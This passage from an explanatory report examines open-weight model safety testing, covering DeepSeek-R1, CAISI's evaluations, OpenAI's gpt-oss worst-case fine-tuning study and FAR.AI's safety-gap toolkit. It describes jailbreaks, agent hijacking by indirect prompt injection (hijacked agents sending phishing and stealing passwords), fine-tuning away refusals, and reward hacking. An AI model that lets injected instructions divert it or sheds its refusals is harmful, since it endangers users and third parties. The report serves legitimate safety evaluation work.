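Donaghy and colleagues are more concerned with how rounding affects training. Even with OLMo's data and recipe, nobody can retrain the model and get exactly the same weights, so nobody can prove that Ai2 used only the data it published. Gensyn forced every calculation in its own model, Open-1B, into a fixed order, which lets outsiders replay any training step and check that it matches exactly. This kind of audit could expose hidden training data, which rerunning a benchmark can't do. Open-1B is weaker than OLMo 2 1B, averaging 50.1% on the OLMES tests against 61.5%, but Gensyn trained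 it on a tenth as much text.

### Leaked questions and dangerous ones

Public test questions tend to leak into training data and inflate scores. NVIDIA checked the data it used in the later stages of training Nemotron 3.5 Super against 30 benchmarks. It used software to shortlist training samples that resembled a test question in wording or meaning, then a language model to judge which were real leaks. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, which made up 0.09% of the data but matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the total, in 22 of the 30 benchmarks.

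Some leaks probably remain. NVIDIA tested the judge on thousands of altered copies of test questions, including paraphrases and translations. The judge detected 87.5% of those from Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond. Because Ai2 and NVIDIA publish training data, outsiders can search it for leaks themselves, which they can't do with most open-weight models.

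Developers can also overfit to a test that hasn't leaked, by repeatedly choosing whichever version of a model scores best on it. Ai2 guards against this by holding some tests back during development, as it did with OLMo 2. It ran none of its held-out tests on Olmo Hybrid before release, so the results couldn't influence the model's development.

For the safety debate, the main weakness of these suites is their coverage. OLMES covers science, common sense and factual knowledge, while NVIDIA's main results for Nemotron 3.5 Super cover areas such as coding, mathematics, office work and understanding images. Neither includes a dedicated test of hacking or of help with biological weapons, and neither measures what a model could do after someone had trained it for harm. A high coding score may hint at hacking ability, but it's a poor substitute for a direct test.

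Developers could run dangerous-capability tests with the same tools, but they have good reason not to publish tasks that contain hazardous knowledge. The answers to a test on a dangerous virus, for example, could end up in the training data of later models.

ARC Prize publishes its testing code and a set of sample games but takes its headline scores from a semi-private set. As a partial solution, a developer could likewise publish the harness and settings for a biology test but give the questions only to a government institute or another trusted tester. Outsiders could then inspect the method but would have to trust the tester for the score.

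## DeepSeek-R1: weights published without safety tools

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek put the weights on Hugging Face under the permissive MIT licence, along with several smaller models distilled from R1 and a paper on how it had trained them. It did not include a guard model or a security benchmark like those Meta had released with Purple Llama. R1 was close to the best models of the time. A week after its release, it shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Google model in a Chatbot Arena ranking that is based on people's votes between pairs of answers and corrects for writing style.

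R1 had some safety training, which DeepSeek describes in the revised text of its paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). During reinforcement learning, R1 wrote 16 answers to each question, and training favoured each answer according to how many standard deviations its score was above or below the mean of the 16. A program could score answers in mathematics and code. For general questions, DeepSeek used other models, including one it had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. That model scored R1's reasoning as well as its final answer. DeepSeek used general questions only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training could teach R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring models.

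Safety training of this sort is easy to remove. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best methods. They looked for five safeguards in R1's documentation, including a test against such fine-tuning, and found no mention of any of them.

### What the Nature version added

Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper in September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* describes R1 as probably the first major language model to go through peer review. In response to the reviewers, DeepSeek added details about the training data and the model's safety. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, welcomed the precedent and said it is very hard to judge whether such systems pose risks if companies don't share much of the process behind them.

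The supplement, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), contains a safety report covering public safety benchmarks, an in-house test of 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, performance in other languages, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). The report also describes the filter on DeepSeek's own chat service. The service first checks each user's message against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another DeepSeek model, V3, with a list of 11 safety standards, and V3's assessment determines whether the service withdraws the answer. DeepSeek published the full instructions to V3 and recommended that other companies running R1 build a similar filter.

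DeepSeek reported results for its own models with and without this filter. In the table, a higher score means safer answers.

| Model | HarmBench | Average of six safety benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 89.3% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 35.0% | 85.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 with filter | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 without filter | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3% | 94.6% |
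| OpenAI o1 | 84.0% | 93.6% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.0% | 95.3% |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 was about as safe as other leading models, and the averages support this when the filter is on. But people who download the weights get the model without the filter, and without it, R1's HarmBench score is much lower than any other in the table. The average understates the difference because R1's scores on the other five benchmarks are the same in both rows.

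DeepSeek attributes the low HarmBench score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for the lyrics of a Louis Armstrong song. A low score would be less worrying for that reason, but the table has only one HarmBench figure per model, so readers can't tell how much of the gap comes from these questions. Some of the unsafe text was in R1's reasoning. When DeepSeek scored only the final answers, the result without the filter rose to 58.0%.

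Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) concluded from the paper that open-source models are particularly vulnerable to attack. Judging by the HarmBench scores, one reason may be that many people will run such a model without a filter. On the in-house test, DeepSeek's filter cut V3's unsafe answers about illegal activity from 17.3% to 3.2%, but refusals rose from 13.9% to 35.5%.

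These additions came eight months after the weights. DeepSeek copied most of the benchmark scores from HELM, a Stanford University testing platform, in April 2025, so this comparison could not have informed its decision to release R1 in January. DeepSeek may have run other tests earlier. The supplement also lists prompts and settings that help outsiders rerun R1's capability tests, but the list omits all six safety benchmarks. The safety report has no section on retrained copies of R1. A critique on Springer Nature's community site, *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, faults the paper for its limited safety evaluations and calls for independent audits.

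### CAISI's evaluation

Because the weights were public, others could test R1 without asking DeepSeek. In the most prominent test, the US government's CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's service.

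NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025, gives the main results:

- **Jailbreaking:** with a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the US models.
- **Agent hijacking:** agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords.
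- **Capability:** the best US model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the US model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models.

Agent hijacking, which CAISI also calls indirect prompt injection, mainly endangers people who use R1 for legitimate work. The jailbreaking result matters to them too, since a company whose chatbot is built on R1 needs it to resist abusive customers. Neither result is much evidence about the risk from malicious people who download R1, because they can retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it. CAISI acknowledged this in its 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, where it tested prompt-based jailbreaks and noted that people who host an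 open-weight model themselves can bypass the safeguards.

The security company HiddenLayer also attacked R1 and found it vulnerable to jailbreaks and prompt injection. It warned that hosting R1 privately could also be risky because of a setting that lets code downloaded with a model run on the user's computer. HiddenLayer sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding vulnerabilities, but anyone with the weights can check its claims. Other researchers used the weights to study how R1 computes its answers. Casper and colleagues cite such work by the company Goodfire.

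### Objections to CAISI's method and framing

In NIST's announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calls the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and says relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI's duties include advancing American leadership in AI. *The DeepSeek Report* (2025), a blog post by the marketing firm Winsome Marketing, argues that nobody can read the evaluation as purely technical, but accepts that the findings may still be right.

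NIST refers to "U.S. models" in general, but all four came from two companies. Hansen (2025), a reporter at MeriTalk, notes that CAISI left out xAI's Grok, which others had found to produce misinformation and hateful language. A wider selection might have made the American results look worse.

The jailbreaking comparison may also have favoured the closed models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights without the filter that DeepSeek uses on its own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 run on their developers' systems, where filters may have blocked some requests before the model answered. If so, the comparison is fair for a company deciding whether to download R1 or pay for GPT-5, but it is a poor way to compare the models' safety training.

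Outsiders can't rerun the private benchmarks, and the announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, without the underlying rates. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the evaluators called their findings preliminary and limited to the areas they tested.

These are good reasons to distrust the rhetoric and the exact numbers, but the main security finding probably still holds. The gap between 94% and 8% is very large, and DeepSeek's own HarmBench score without the filter also supports the finding.

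### What other developers reported

Like DeepSeek, other developers often said little about safeguards for open weights. Casper and colleagues surveyed ten model families. Among organisations that had released general-purpose models in 2025, they chose the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and took the most downloaded family from each. They looked for five practices: data curation for safety, tamper-resistant training, tampering evaluations, staged deployment, and provenance methods, which identify a model and trace how others have changed it.

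Of the six developers that reported some data curation, IBM wrote the most about it, with a whole section in its Granite 3.3 documentation. OpenAI (gpt-oss), NVIDIA (Nemotron Nano) and Microsoft (Phi-4) wrote about a paragraph each, while Alibaba (Qwen3) and Google (Gemma 3) wrote no more than three sentences. Some of these passages describe later safety fine-tuning, which is less likely to survive tampering than filtering the original training data.

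OpenAI's tampering evaluations of gpt-oss, described in a separate paper, were the only ones in the survey. Developers reported no tamper-resistant training, staged deployment or provenance methods for any of the ten models. The documentation for R1, LLaDA-8B, LG's EXAONE-Deep and Z.ai's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five practices. Casper and colleagues found similar gaps among image and video generators commonly used to make deepfakes.

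Casper and colleagues caution that "no mention" does not mean a developer skipped a method, and that they did not intend the survey as a scorecard. Developers may not use these methods, may use them without reporting it, or may be waiting for methods that work. The survey also excludes ordinary refusal training, jailbreak tests and guard models, because these are not specific to open weights or are easy to switch off. R1 could therefore have safety training and still get five blanks. The filter and jailbreak tests in the Nature supplement would not have filled any of them.

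### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, also has public weights. Its technical report includes benchmark scores. CAISI (2026) tested V4 in April 2026 using the settings DeepSeek recommends for running the model. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI placed it close to GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

CAISI first reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, to rule out a faulty copy of the model. It had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 look bad. V4 nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond (90% against 91%) but trailed it (44% against 60%) on PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another language.

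To combine the results, CAISI assumed that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)), then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the scores. Each 200 points on the resulting scale triples the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so Opus had about three times V4's odds on any given task.

DeepSeek may have reported the tests that suited V4, or trained it on material resembling the public tests. The harness could also have affected the scores, since CAISI used the same simple agent for every model and says its scores on one coding benchmark tend to be lower than other testers'. CAISI also called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

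CAISI's V4 report covers only capability and cost. It has no jailbreaking or hijacking results, so it doesn't show whether V4 is more secure than R1-0528.

### Can outside testing replace the developer's?

A defender of DeepSeek could argue, with some justification, that publishing the weights itself contributed to safety, because outsiders can test a model more credibly than the company that made it. DeepSeek judged R1's safety comparable to that of its rivals, but CAISI found the updated version, R1-0528, far easier to jailbreak than the US models. Outsiders also corrected the impression that V4's reported scores gave.

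CAISI published its R1 results more than eight months after the release. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing sites had risen by nearly 1,000% since January. A company could still use the results to decide to add a filter or choose another model, but they came too late to affect the release of the weights, which can't be reversed. A basic jailbreak test before January would have given DeepSeek much of the same information in time to act on it.

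Relying on outsiders also moves the cost of testing from the developer to governments, universities and users. R1 needs the same expensive hardware as V3 because DeepSeek built it on V3's base model. Adversarial fine-tuning costs more than just running the model, since the tester also has to train it. Outsiders also choose what to test, and they may leave out what matters most for a particular release, as CAISI did when it left security out of its V4 report.

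The missing tests may have done little harm in R1's case. In July 2025, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in *Beyond the Binary* that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. CAISI's finding that DeepSeek trailed the best US models also suggests that R1 added few new dangerous abilities, although the strongest US models were closed and had safeguards that users could not simply remove.

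The argument for relying on outsiders weakens as open models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can, after very little evaluation, freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Outsiders can prevent this only if the developer gives them access before the release and is willing to delay it because of what they find.

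## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two text-only reasoning models, under the Apache 2.0 licence on August 5, 2025. The larger has 117 billion parameters and fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics chip, while the smaller runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before publishing the weights, OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and results. Meta's CWM report, published a month later, did not include this kind of test.

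### Why testing the shipped model gives a lower bound

Someone who downloads a model's weights can train away its refusals, connect it to a web browser, write better software for it to run commands with, let it attempt a task hundreds of times, or train it further in the subject they care about.

The worst case is the highest score a model could reach on a test of dangerous skills after any changes an attacker has the resources to make. It can't be lower than the shipped model's score, because the attacker could leave the model unchanged, but it can be much higher. On long-form questions about creating a biological threat, gpt-oss-120b scored 0% as released because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and changed nothing else, it scored 62.5%.

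An adversarial fine-tuning test strictly gives only a lower bound on what a model can be made to do, because someone may find a more effective change than the testers did. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that its hacking scores probably understate the model's ability, since better tools or methods could raise them substantially. Yet Infosecurity Magazine (2025) quotes Eric Wallace, one of the researchers, describing the aim as a "rough 'upper bound'" on possible harm. He could be right in practice if OpenAI is better at retraining its model than anyone who will attack it, because real attackers should then fall short of OpenAI's result.

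### The assumed attacker and the tests

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could give gpt-oss a lot of extra training but couldn't build a model as good from scratch.

OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with gpt-oss by applying its own best training methods to the model. It trained the model to comply with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering the model's general abilities. It also made separate versions for biology and hacking, but not for AI self-improvement, the third kind of risk it tracks. Wallace and colleagues judged that the model was not close to a dangerous level in self-improvement and that a little more training was unlikely to change this.

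OpenAI compared the altered model with its closed model o3. For biology, it added three open-weight models to the comparison: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The biology tests used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker might get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

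### Biology: close to o3 on knowledge, behind on laboratory work

The table gives the scores from OpenAI's four internal biology tests, in percent.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b as released | gpt-oss-120b altered | o3 | R1-0528 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3 Thinking | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge: multiple-choice questions on practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 68.0 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 68.7 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 80 |
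| Long-form questions on creating a biological threat | 0.0 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 74.4 | 66.6 | 76.8 | about 20 |
| ProtocolQA: finding mistakes in published laboratory protocols | 26.5 | 28.2 | 39.2 | 23.8 | 15.4 | 22.1 | 54 |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding mistakes in unpublished protocols | 23.0 | 25.7 | 32.2 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 16.7 | 36.4 |

The altered model was well behind o3 on both protocol tests, by 11 and 6.5 points, but scored almost the same on the other two. Wallace and colleagues write that the altered model was one point ahead on tacit knowledge, although their plotted scores put it 1.2 points behind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's thesis on open-weight models, also uses the 1.2-point figure, and OpenAI's model card ranks o3 first. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

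Compared with the best open model on each test, the altered model scored about one point higher on tacit knowledge, four higher on ProtocolQA and seven higher on TroubleshootingBench. It scored five points lower on the long-form questions, which Wallace and colleagues attribute to noise. They conclude that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what open models already offered. The lead on TroubleshootingBench deserves more attention than the average suggests, because scientists wrote that test from procedures they had used themselves and that were not online, so models are less likely to have seen the answers. Even the released version of gpt-oss did significantly better on it than the other open models. But the test has only 52 questions, so a seven-point lead is a difference of about four questions.

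The comparison was also uneven. The altered model and o3 could browse the web, but the other open models could not, and OpenAI did not retrain them. Their worst-case scores are probably higher than the table shows, so the true lead of gpt-oss is probably smaller. This bias works against OpenAI's conclusion, which makes it somewhat stronger.

Most of the improvement came from the simplest changes. Removing refusals accounted for most of the gain on the long-form questions, and adding a browser raised the tacit knowledge score from 67.0% to 75.4%. The extra biology training added only 0.3 points on that test and between 1.1 and 4.6 points on the others. This could mean the model was already close to the best score it could reach, or that OpenAI's biology training wasn't very effective. Either way, an attacker would not need millions of dollars to get most of the way to the worst case OpenAI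 found.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On these, the altered model scored about the same as o3 on average, and three to five points higher than R1-0528 with browsing. It beat o3 on knowledge of human pathogens (53.6% against 49.0%) but trailed it on questions that only a few specialists can answer (47.9% against 54.8%). The paper's headline finding that altered gpt-oss "underperforms" o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's. SecureBio did rate the altered model below o3 in overall reliability and depth in its wider assessment, which included people trying to get harmful help from the model.

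### Hacking: little gain from retraining

For hacking, Wallace and colleagues used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a program or decode a message to find a hidden string. They trained the model on easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. OpenAI estimated each model's pass@12 from 16 attempts at each challenge. The altered model scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error.

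OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, where an attack requires a series of steps such as finding a weak server, stealing credentials and moving to another machine. Without hints, no model completed an attack on any of the networks.

The changes that had helped in biology helped little here. The released model never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. The altered model could search the web but didn't try to in 74% of its attempts, and searching helped it make progress in only 4%. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing tools and giving up on promising approaches too soon, and had little to do with hacking knowledge.

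Attackers can also keep trying. To estimate how much this would help, Wallace and colleagues fitted their results to the formula pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt and *k* is the number of attempts. An *α* of 1 means the attempts are independent, and a smaller *α* allows for the model repeating the same mistakes. By this estimate, the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live network would be hard to hide.

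### How the result fed the release decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company tracks abilities that could cause severe harm. Under it, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning study and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or hacking, even after the extra training. Wallace and colleagues did not set out to make that judgement, but they say their findings contributed to the decision to release.

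Much of the biology argument depends on the comparison with o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold, so a model no better than o3 should be below it too. But METR (2025), a research non-profit that reviewed the study for OpenAI, said o3 was close to the threshold. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July, weeks before it released gpt-oss. The altered model was therefore below the High threshold, but probably not far below it.

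OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. At first it mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, and SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through the work and scored close to gpt-oss on most tests, so OpenAI concluded that the release would not be a significant advance. The same model would have looked like a bigger advance a little earlier. Wallace and colleagues recognise that relying only on such comparisons is dangerous, because small advances by different developers could add up to a dangerous level of capability without any one release standing out.

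OpenAI has not published its exact threshold for High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that also considers threat models and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Fixing thresholds before seeing the results is much better than choosing them afterwards, but outsiders can't verify that OpenAI did so, or tell how bad a result would have stopped it from releasing the weights.

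### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, a researcher who studies AI agents that exploit software flaws, to review its method before the release. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from an altered version of o4-mini, another OpenAI model, and had an hour to question OpenAI's researchers.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they considered most urgent. Several of the changes affected the biology results:

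- OpenAI fixed an earlier version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance, and reran every model on it.
- It added training material on laboratory protocols, the area where the model was furthest behind experts.
- It added TroubleshootingBench, with questions that models were unlikely to have seen.
- It reported refusals separately from failures, so that readers could tell an unwilling model from an incapable one.

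ProtocolQA mattered because it was the only one of OpenAI's four earlier biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. One recommendation was to drop the test from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it provided a safety signal no other test did. This was reasonable, but it meant that the case for o3 being below High depended heavily on one imperfect test. TroubleshootingBench reduced this dependence somewhat, since o3 scored below the experts there too.

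OpenAI also rejected a proposal to measure what an attacker could do by using an open model wherever a closed one refuses. It said closed models already answered nearly all of the test questions, because most of them are harmless in themselves, so the exercise would reveal little about real malicious tasks. That is a fair objection to using the existing tests, but it leaves the risk from combining models unmeasured.

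OpenAI accepted recommendations only if it could carry them out within 14 business days using data it could obtain, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR counted eight of its 17 recommendations as fully implemented, including five of the six urgent ones, while OpenAI counted nine. Under a non-disclosure agreement, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft concerning the threshold criteria. METR says the removal did not change its conclusions. The review is useful evidence that the method improved, although METR was not free to publish everything it had seen.

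### What OpenAI published

With the weights, OpenAI published the model card, the paper by Wallace and colleagues, and basic code for connecting the models to tools such as a browser. The model card also reports tests of the models as shipped, which matter to companies that want to build on them. Known jailbreaks worked about as rarely on gpt-oss-120b as on o4-mini. But gpt-oss-120b was worse than o4-mini at putting an operator's instructions ahead of a user's. When users tried to extract the operator's hidden instructions, it protected them 83% of the time, compared with 99% for o4-mini.

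On release day, OpenAI also started a public red-teaming challenge, a contest to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, with a $500,000 prize fund. Infosecurity Magazine reports that entrants could each submit up to five problems, such as deception, sabotage or reward hacking, where a model finds a shortcut to a high score without doing the task. Judges from several AI labs, including OpenAI, would score entries on how severe, widespread, new and reproducible the problems were. Entrants could also earn credit for sharing their testing tools. Entries closed on August 26, and the organisers planned to announce the winners in mid-September and hold an online workshop in October.

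The challenge paid outsiders to look for problems that OpenAI might not have thought of, and the shared tools could help test other models. It began after the weights were public, so it could not affect the decision to release them. It covered only the smaller model, and most of its topics concerned how a model misbehaves by itself, whereas the fine-tuning study examined what a malicious person could train a model to do.

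Outsiders can repeat only parts of the fine-tuning study:

| Part of the study | What outsiders have |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The released weights, though OpenAI tested a near-final version with similar abilities |
| Retraining | An outline of the method, without the altered weights |
| Biology tests | The public questions on which OpenAI based its version of ProtocolQA, but not its tacit knowledge questions |
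| Hacking tests | Challenges from public competitions, and descriptions of the simulated networks |
| Comparison with o3 | The ordinary version of o3, but not the one without refusals |

Wallace and colleagues shared only high-level details of the training to avoid instructing attackers. That is a good reason, but it means an outsider has to design a new attack and can't check OpenAI's directly. If the outsider's retrained model clearly outscored OpenAI's on the same test, that would show OpenAI had underestimated the worst case. A lower score would show little, because the outsider might be worse at retraining models.

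Other checks so far have been narrower. Meta did not retrain gpt-oss-120b when it used the model as a baseline for CWM. In Meta's hacking tests the model sometimes avoided a challenge, whereas Wallace and colleagues saw no refusals in theirs. Differences in prompts or tools may explain the discrepancy. ICLR, a machine learning conference, accepted *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* for 2026, but conference reviewers normally judge a paper without repeating its experiments.

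### Was OpenAI a strong enough attacker?

OpenAI is probably better at retraining gpt-oss than almost anyone else who will try. It built the model, had the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, and could draw on specialist data. Simulating a skilled attacker also makes sense even though the definition of High is about novices, because novices can download a model that someone else has altered.

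Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes that they specify six things: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Wallace and colleagues are fairly specific about skill, infrastructure and money, but don't say how long their attacker can keep working. This is a significant omission for open weights because an attacker can return to the same files for years, whereas OpenAI had a release to prepare.

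Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short. Their training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and their tools were basic. They also didn't try putting back the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, and they accept that doing so might have improved the model more than their method did.

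The study did not cover everyone who might make the model more dangerous. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate research and then publishes the new weights, which others could misuse. With a large enough budget, such a company might go well beyond what OpenAI tried. A state weapons programme could also exceed the budget assumed in the study, although it might have less need of an open model.

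### Benchmarks and real harm

Most of the biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. They cover steps likely to hold an attacker back, such as working out why an experiment failed. A model that does badly on them will probably be a poor guide for a novice. A good score is harder to interpret, because answering a written question is much easier than growing a pathogen in a laboratory. On the long-form questions, for example, the altered gpt-oss and all three other open models scored more than three times the approximate expert baseline, which is better evidence of the test's limits than of the models' ability to replace experts.

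The gpt-oss study did not include a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks with and without the model. Such a trial would provide more direct evidence, but it would be slow, and because it would have to use safe tasks, it would still measure the real danger only indirectly.

Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to use, which Wallace and colleagues mention as a limitation. This may matter a good deal here, because R1 needs far more expensive hardware than gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single chip. If two models have similar scores but many more people can run and retrain one of them, releasing that one adds more risk than you would expect from the scores.

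Wallace and colleagues draw a more limited conclusion from the hacking tests. They say a high score would not prove that a model had High capability, but a low one strongly suggests that it lacks skills needed to carry out an attack on its own. This reasoning works for an autonomous attacker, but it provides less assurance about a skilled human who uses the model for parts of an attack and takes over when it gets stuck.

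### How long the result lasts

The hacking result is the more likely of the two to go out of date. A better harness can often reduce the model's bad time management and clumsy tool use, and people can keep building better harnesses around the same weights. OpenAI's own results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much difference a harness can make. Wallace and colleagues tried a few other methods, none of which added more than four percentage points, but they couldn't test tools developed after their study.

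The marginal risk of gpt-oss has probably fallen over the same period, because attackers can now choose stronger open models such as DeepSeek V4. But the danger from gpt-oss itself may have grown as tools improved. The 2025 finding that it is below the High threshold therefore needs retesting, even if the finding that it adds little marginal risk still holds.

OpenAI later released gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of both gpt-oss models fine-tuned to classify text according to a policy the operator supplies. Like Llama Guard, they are optional filters. OpenAI also tested them as chatbots, because people can use open models in ways the developer doesn't intend. It did not repeat the 2025 worst-case study, reasoning that it had trained the new models without any additional biology or hacking data. This seems sound, because anyone wanting a dangerous model could already start from the original gpt-oss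 weights. But any mistake in the original study carries over to the new models.

Wallace and colleagues don't expect such reassuring results to last. If AI keeps improving at a similar pace, they write, even small open models may reach High capability. A developer could then run the same test, find that the model is clearly dangerous, and have no reliable way to make its weights safe to publish. They suggest research into ways to stop users from training a model for particular tasks, and stronger societal defences against biological and cyber attacks.

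## Deep Ignorance: safeguards meant to survive modification

If a model failed a worst-case test like OpenAI's, its developer would need a safeguard that stays with the weights and still works after others train them further, which rules out guard models.

Researchers have tried three main ways of building protection into the weights. With refusal training, the developer teaches a model to decline harmful requests, but the model keeps the knowledge it would need to answer them. With unlearning, the developer retrains a trained model to do badly on a hazardous subject. With data filtering, the developer removes text about the subject before training, so that the model never learns it.

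### The safety gap

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, has published a toolkit that measures how much dangerous ability a model's refusals conceal. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines "effective dangerous capabilities" as a model's capacity to give accurate, actionable instructions in response to harmful requests. The safety gap is the difference in this capacity between the released model and the same model without its safeguards.

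A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which nobody could safely publish. The toolkit therefore combines two tests. One measures compliance, the share of openly harmful questions that a model answers, using 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber attacks. The other measures accuracy on WMDP, nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. (Meta used the biology part of WMDP to test CWM.) The toolkit multiplies accuracy by compliance to get the estimate.

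For example, a model might answer 60% of the knowledge questions correctly and comply with 10% of harmful requests. Its usable capability is then 0.60 × 0.10, or 6%. If someone removes its refusals and compliance rises to 95% while its knowledge stays the same, its usable capability rises to 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. The safety gap is the difference, 51 percentage points.

Dombrowski and colleagues measured this gap in two model families, Llama-3 (1 billion to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion to 72 billion). They removed the safeguards either by fine-tuning on a few dozen examples or by suppressing the model's tendency to refuse. This barely changed accuracy on the biology questions, which rose with size from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. However, most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while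 the altered ones complied with up to 95%.

The gap therefore grew with model size in both families. Most of the Llama models, as shipped, scored below 5% on the combined measure regardless of size, because the larger models knew more but still refused. A developer who tested only the shipped versions would have seen almost no increase in danger from the smallest model to the largest.

The combined score is a rough measure. A model that guesses at random gets about 25% of four-option questions right, so with 95% compliance it would score about 24%. The increase in scores with model size is better evidence than any single score. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that a model may do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless substitutes, in which case the toolkit overestimates the risk. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also made the Llama models' answers worse. An AI judge typically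 rated their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 points lower, though suppressing refusals caused little damage.

Both families had only ordinary safety training, so the results don't show how well a method designed to resist tampering would do.

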